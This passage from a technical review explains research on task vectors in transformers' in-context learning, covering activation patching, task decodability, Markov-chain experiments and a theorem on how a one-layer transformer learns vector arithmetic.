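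Every prompt began with a placeholder token, followed by alternating inputs and answers. Yang and colleagues extracted a task vector by recording the hidden state at an answer, then patched it over the placeholder in a prompt that contained a new input but no examples. The mean squared error was about 0.25 with the patch, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. It was somewhat less than 0.25 when the examples were in the prompt. The best vectors came from the second of the three layers. A task vector can therefore form without training on language or a training objective designed to produce one.

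However, when an arrow separated each input from its answer, as in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, none of four extraction methods found a usable task vector. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have learned from text what an arrow means and so use it to collect information about the task, while a newly trained model treats it like any other position. This can't be the whole explanation, because the linear transformers of Dong and colleagues were not trained on text either and still formed task vectors at an arrow.

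Larger models did not consistently form clearer task vectors. On a task with six weights to infer, the vector became less distinct as Yang and colleagues added layers. In an ordinary eight-layer model it was almost no better than guessing, although the model could still solve the task from examples. A deeper model can perhaps compute the answer directly from the examples in one pass, without needing to store $w$. Widening the hidden states from 64 to 256 numbers also weakened the vector on this task, but made it clearer on another. In that second task, the answer was $(ax + b) \bmod 1000$, with only nine possible combinations of $a$ and $b$, and each number was a separate token with its own learned vector.

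Limiting attention to the last three to seven positions had the opposite effect to adding layers. In a five-layer model, the vector remained stable with this limit, whereas with ordinary attention it faded after the first few examples. However, the limit made predictions from the examples slightly worse. Presumably the model had to carry the task information from one answer to the next because it could no longer attend to all the examples.

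These results show that a model can infer a task without storing it in one vector at one position, so a failed patch in a large model does not show that the model failed to recognise the task. Extraction can also require many prompts. Yang and colleagues used 50 for each task, and with only one, the vector from the ordinary three-layer model was no better than guessing.

### Adding task vectors to the training objective

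If ordinary training doesn't reliably produce a task vector, one can train the model to form one. Yang and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\ell\big(M_\theta(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big) + \ell\big(M_\theta(x_{\text{test}};\, \tau_i),\, f(x_{\text{test}})\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $f$ is the task, $P_i$ is a prompt with $i$ examples, and $\ell$ is the prediction error. The first term is the usual training loss. The second is the error on a prompt without examples after patching in $\tau_i$, the hidden state after the $i$th example at a layer chosen in advance. Training then pushes the model to put all the task information it needs into $\tau_i$.

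In eight-layer models, this brought predictions from the vector close to predictions from the examples, provided the chosen layer was in the middle or later. It did not reduce accuracy with examples in the prompt. The models also performed better on some prompts unlike those in training. For example, the model for the number-token task recovered much better than an ordinary one when the rule changed after the first few examples. But models for the weights task did worse than ordinary ones when the inputs or weights were much larger than in training. The second term also gives the model more predictions to learn from at every step, so a fairer comparison would give the ordinary model the same number.

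The same method helped on sequences from hidden Markov models and finite automata, two kinds of simple random text generator, and again made the models more robust to wrong answers among the examples. These results show that a transformer can work well when it has to pass a task through one vector, but they don't show whether a language model does so without being made to.

### Task encoding and decoding emerge together

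Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tracked the two stages of Hendel and colleagues' account during training. They call the stages task encoding, which writes the task into the hidden state, and task decoding, which acts on it. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model with 9.5 million parameters on another version of the weights task. Each input had 16 numbers, but only four of the 16 weights were non-zero, and these four always belonged to one of four fixed, non-overlapping groups.

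A model that doesn't recognise the group has to estimate 16 weights and may need as many as 16 examples to do so, while one that does has only four weights left to estimate. The model's errors after different numbers of examples therefore indicate which method it uses.

Early in training, the hidden states for all four groups overlapped, and the errors resembled those of a 16-weight method. Then the states for one group separated from the rest, and the error on that group dropped sharply. The other three groups separated later in training, and the model reached the error of a four-weight method on all of them. In one of the repeated runs, however, the error fell in the same way for all four groups.

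Han and colleagues then replaced the hidden states at layer 5 with the average state for one of the groups. While three groups still shared a cluster, swapping their averages did little harm, but swapping averages between that cluster and the separate group raised the error sharply. By the end of training, substituting the average of any wrong group raised the error considerably, while substituting the average of the right group lowered it. The model's predictions therefore depended on the separation at both stages.

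The timing makes sense because gradient descent probably has to improve the encoding and the decoder together. The encoding reduces the loss only if a later layer uses it, and the decoder can't tell tasks apart until their hidden states differ.

Separation also depends on whether the tasks require different methods. When Han and colleagues used eight groups in two sets, with overlaps within each set, the model separated the two sets but not the groups within them. The paper's results for mixtures of regression types conflict. The main text reports that linear, sparse and leaky-ReLU regression overlapped in the hidden states, apparently because one method can solve all three. An appendix reports clear separation, but for a different list of regression types.

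### Task decodability in language models

To measure separation in language models, Han and colleagues defined task decodability. They take 100 prompts for each task and record the hidden state just before the answer. For each state, they find the ten most similar states from the other prompts and let these vote on the task. If $\hat z(h)$ is the winning task and $z$ the true one, then

$$\mathrm{TD} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(h,z)\in S} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat z(h) = z\big]$$

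where $S$ is the set of all recorded states with their tasks. A score of 1 means that every state has mostly neighbours from its own task. The score is only informative if the tasks have similar inputs, since otherwise the input words alone could separate them. Han and colleagues therefore used two families of similar tasks. In one, the model sees a sentence and has to give its first noun, verb or other part of speech. In the other, it has to apply an unnamed logical operation, such as AND or XOR, to two five-digit binary numbers.

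In Llama-3.1-8B, tasks with higher decodability generally had higher accuracy. The noun, pronoun, AND and OR tasks separated well, while the adjective, preposition, XOR and XNOR tasks overlapped with a control task whose answers were random. Patching in an average state for the right task improved performance on the well-separated tasks by up to about 14%, but on the overlapping ones by only about 2%. Decodability also correlated with accuracy in larger Llama and Gemma models and in Mamba, which is not a transformer. In OLMo-7B, decodability and accuracy rose together gradually over pretraining, without the small model's sudden drops in error.

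Han and colleagues went on to change the model and the prompts, to see whether better encoding causes better answers. These were the averages for Llama-3.1-8B with four examples:

| Change | Parts of speech: decodability | Accuracy (%) | Logical operations: decodability | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5 | 0.43 | 26.2 |
| Fine-tuning the first 10 layers | 0.95 | 69.4 | 0.85 | 90.2 |
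| Fine-tuning the last 10 layers | 0.68 | 33.9 | 0.43 | 66.3 |
| Better prompting | 0.97 | 34.4 | 0.90 | 57.2 |

Fine-tuning, or further training, worked much better on the first ten layers than on the last ten. Han and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning the early layers improved task encoding. That seems plausible, but changing those layers also changes the input to the later ones.

The other rows show that decodability is neither necessary nor sufficient for good answers. Fine-tuning the last ten layers raised accuracy on logical operations by 40 points but could not change decodability, which was measured in earlier layers. Prompting gave the highest decodability of all on parts of speech, yet accuracy there stayed at 34.4%. A model may encode the task of finding the first adjective and still pick the wrong word.

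### Where the task and the query combine

Decoding a task vector or patching it successfully does not show whether it combines with the query word by addition. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) tested this directly in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained some six-layer models on rolls of three biased dice and others on three Markov chains over six symbols. A Markov chain is a table that gives the probabilities of the next symbol for each current symbol. The chain is like a relation and the current symbol is like a query word, because the model needs both to predict what follows.

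They defined the task vector $\theta_k$ as the average hidden state for task $k$ after a long context, minus the average over all tasks. The hidden state at position $t$ should then be close to

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the overall average, $\nu_{s_t}$ is a vector for the current symbol $s_t$, and the weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are at least zero and sum to 1. After a few symbols, the model can't yet know which chain it is reading, and the state contains a mixture of task vectors. As the evidence accumulates, one weight approaches 1. The weights closely followed the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to each chain given the symbols so far.

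Yan and colleagues looked for where the sum fails to hold by measuring how much of the variation in the state across combinations of task and symbol comes from an interaction between the two. This share is zero if the state is exactly a task vector plus a symbol vector.

| Data | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
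| Markov chains | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

The rows differ because the next roll of a die does not depend on the current one, so the model never has to combine the die with the current number. In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends on both the chain and the current symbol, and the interaction between them grows in the layers where the model prepares its prediction. In the middle of this model, the state is close to "relation plus query word", but later layers still have to compute the answer from that sum. This fits the view of function vectors as signals that later layers act on.

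Yan and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these vectors. They replaced the mixture in the hidden state with a randomly chosen one and compared the model's output with the correct prediction for the new mixture. For Markov chains, the replacement reduced the KL divergence between the two from 0.23 to 0.06. When they assigned the task vectors to the wrong chains or rotated them within their plane, the divergence was between 0.14 and 0.20.

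Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, identified the components that carry out such a computation. Their models had two layers and learned from $K$ Markov chains over ten states. When $K$ was small, the model learned to recognise the chain in three steps:

1. The first attention layer and feed-forward layer turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$.
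2. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, which gives the task vector.
3. The second feed-forward layer takes the task vector together with the current state and produces the prediction.

In symbols, with $\hat\pi_n$ for the predicted probabilities,

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

The first step has to be nonlinear, because if $\lambda$ were a sum of one vector for each state, averaging would leave only the frequency of each state and lose which states follow which. To test the second step, Gibson and colleagues gave the model a sequence from chain A but patched in the task vector from chain B. The model then predicted the next state according to B's table.

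The last step can't be plain addition either. Suppose the task vector added a fixed amount to each next state's logit, whatever the current state. For two chains A and B, the difference $\log P_A(j \mid i) - \log P_B(j \mid i)$ would then be the same for every current state $i$, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the next state $j$. Randomly drawn transition tables almost never have this property. A model that learns such chains needs a decoder that combines the task with the current state in some other way, and the second feed-forward layer provides one.

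### Familiar tasks and new ones

The models of Gibson and colleagues also learned from context without task vectors. When trained on more than about 94 chains, they first developed an induction head, which works for any chain, including new ones. If there were no more than roughly 7,000 chains, they later switched to recognising the chains they knew, which gives better predictions from short sequences. By extrapolation, models trained on more chains than that should keep the induction head indefinitely.

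Gibson and colleagues propose a different explanation for each threshold. The lower threshold seems to depend on which mechanism forms first. It doubled when they slowed the induction head's formation, and rose tenfold when they made memorisation easier by giving the model the identity of the current chain. The upper threshold appears to depend on how many tables the model can store and retrieve. In a simplified model, removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the corresponding threshold by a factor of ten.

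Yan and colleagues found a similar division inside single models. They trained models on three common tasks and varied the number of rare ones. When there were many rare tasks, the hidden states for unfamiliar tasks were nearly at right angles to the task vectors of the common ones. In the Markov model, removing the directions of those task vectors eliminated all the benefit that context gave on common tasks, but only 13% of the benefit on unfamiliar ones. Removing another small set of directions eliminated only 2% of the benefit on common tasks, but almost 100% on unfamiliar ones.

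If language models work similarly, a task vector mainly selects a task the model has already learned. "Capital of" is a natural candidate because it is familiar from pretraining, but an arbitrary rule that appears only in the prompt may require a different mechanism. Yan and colleagues found similar geometry in most of the 12 pretrained models they examined, using Todd and colleagues' word tasks and unnatural variants, but they did not intervene on those models.

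They also constructed a case with no task vector. Each task was a string of 20 balanced brackets, scattered among random symbols. To predict the next bracket, the model has to keep track of the whole string so far, and its hidden states tracked it. Even after a long context, the hidden states did not settle into a fixed vector for the task plus one for the recent symbols.

### A theorem about addition

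Random Markov chains have no offsets for a model to discover. In *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) study whether a transformer trained on data that already contain perfect offsets will learn to use them.

In their data, each task has a task direction $a$ and an item direction $b$. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles to each other and to the directions of all other tasks. For one task, leaving out noise and other meanings of the words,

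$$\text{query} = 0.1a + b, \qquad \text{answer} = a + b$$

If $a$ stands for "capital of" and $b$ for what Poland and Warsaw have in common, the vector for Poland contains a little of $a$ and the vector for Warsaw contains much more. A second pair in the same task has $-b$ in place of $b$. In both pairs, the answer minus the query is $0.9a$, so the four word vectors form an exact parallelogram.

Now add the task direction to the query:

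$$(0.1a + b) + a = 1.1a + b$$

The model scales all the word vectors to length 1, then scores each word by the dot product with its vector. The answer vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so its score is $(1.1 + 1)/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.48$. The query word scores $(0.11 + 1)/\sqrt{1.01} \approx 1.10$. The table compares the scores with and without the addition.

| Word | Vector before scaling | Score without $a$ | Score with $a$ added |
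|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | $a + b$ | 0.78 | 1.48 |
| Query word | $0.1a + b$ | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Name of the task | $a$ | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Answer of the other pair | $a - b$ | −0.64 | 0.07 |

Without the addition, the query word ranks first, as it usually did in the word2vec tests that allowed it as an answer. Adding $a$ is enough to put the right answer first without excluding any words. The other capital scores far lower because the query word supplies $b$.

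### What the model has to learn

The transformer in the theorem has one layer with a single attention head. If $x_1, \dots, x_L$ are the token vectors and the query word comes last, the output is

$$h = x_L + \frac{u}{\|u\|}, \qquad u = \sum_{l<L} A_l V x_l$$

The softmax weights $A_l$ and the value matrix $V$ are learned. The head collects information from the tokens before the query, the normalisation scales the result to length 1, and the residual stream adds the query word. The architecture therefore guarantees that the model adds some vector to the query, and training has to make that vector point along $a$.

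Bu and colleagues first train the model on single questions with answers, such as a question about the capital of Japan. In their idealised version, one token in the question is $a$ plus some noise, and the other tokens before the query word are irrelevant. They prove that gradient descent then makes the added vector approach the right task direction, while its cosine with every other direction in the data becomes negligible. The probability of a wrong answer falls below any chosen level if the model is wide enough, the training set large enough and the noise small enough.

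The proof tracks two quantities for each task. One is $a^\top V a$, which measures how strongly the value matrix passes on the task direction $a$. The other measures how strongly a query word that contains some of $a$ attends to earlier tokens that also contain it. The query needs its small component $0.1a$ because it helps the head attend to those tokens. At first, $a^\top V a$ grows at a steady rate and attention to the task grows at an increasing rate. As the norm of the head's output grows, the normalisation shrinks the gradients, and the growth of both quantities slows.

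Although the model trained only on single questions, it also works on prompts that list word pairs, such as countries and capitals. Every word in the examples contains some of $a$, and the trained value matrix passes on only the task directions. The vector from one prompt can then be added to any other query word in the same task. This is an idealized version of Merullo and colleagues' transplant from Poland to China. The theorem also covers item directions absent from training, because the residual stream carries them to the output without the head having to learn them.

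### Why training on word pairs fails here

The result changes if the model trains on lists of word pairs from the start. The tokens before the query now contain item directions as well as the task direction. By chance, some items appear with particular answers more often than others in the training data, and the value matrix learns to pass on their directions too. The head then adds a mixture of $a$ and $b$ instead of $a$ alone, and Bu and colleagues prove that the error stays at a constant level.

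Suppose, for example, that the head adds $0.6a + 0.8b$. For a query word with the opposite item, the sum is

$$(0.1a - b) + (0.6a + 0.8b) = 0.7a - 0.2b$$

The right answer, $a - b$, now scores only 0.64 after scaling, and the task name scores 0.70. The added vector has cancelled most of the information identifying the country in the question.

In simulations with two tasks and vectors of 3,000 numbers, the error was about 0.2 after training on word pairs and close to zero after training on questions. The model trained on word pairs made 5,000 passes through the data, compared with 2,000 for the model trained on questions, so its higher error was not due to too little training. Training on lists of several questions with answers gave the same constant error as training on word pairs, because these lists also put other items before the query.

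However, not all transformers need to train on single questions. Yang and colleagues and Han and colleagues both found task vectors in models trained only on lists of input-answer pairs. Those models had more layers and different data, and could perhaps separate the task from the items in ways that a single head can't. The accidental pattern that causes the failure should also weaken with more data, because the signs of the items in a prompt are independent. Repeating the simulation with many more than the 200 training samples that Bu and colleagues used would show how much of the error is due to the small sample.

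### What the theorem does not explain

Bu and colleagues limit their claim to some factual recall tasks with one-token answers. They chose the data model partly because the layer 22 vectors of GPT-2 Medium roughly matched it when plotted in two and three dimensions. The theorem assumes that the word vectors have this geometry before training starts, and keeps them fixed during training.

This assumes much of what needs explaining. Warsaw's vector already contains the same $b$ as Poland's, so the model doesn't have to learn that the two belong together, only to add the direction that all capitals share. In GPT-2, the parallelograms for encyclopedic relations were barely better than chance in the input vectors, and the theorem doesn't show how training produces whatever structure exists in later layers.

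The data also contain none of the relations for which addition is most doubtful. Each query word has a unique answer that shares its item direction, so no two countries have the same language, and no two words are each other's answers, as opposites would be. Real concepts are also not exactly at right angles, and Bu and colleagues note that Merullo and colleagues' vector for capitals does not exactly match the model's representation of the word "capital".

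The theorem also differs from the GPT-2 account in that an attention head supplies the added vector and there is no separate nonlinear feed-forward layer. This vector is closer to a function vector than to the FFN output vector of Merullo and colleagues, but it works by addition alone, with no later layers to act on it.

A stronger experiment would start with random word vectors for countries and capitals, let them change during training, and provide the pairs only through the training text. The model could then store the pairs as a lookup table in its feed-forward layers, or move the word vectors until a single offset maps every country to its capital. Running the experiment on both a one-to-one relation and one where many query words share an answer would show whether the type of relation determines which solution a transformer learns.
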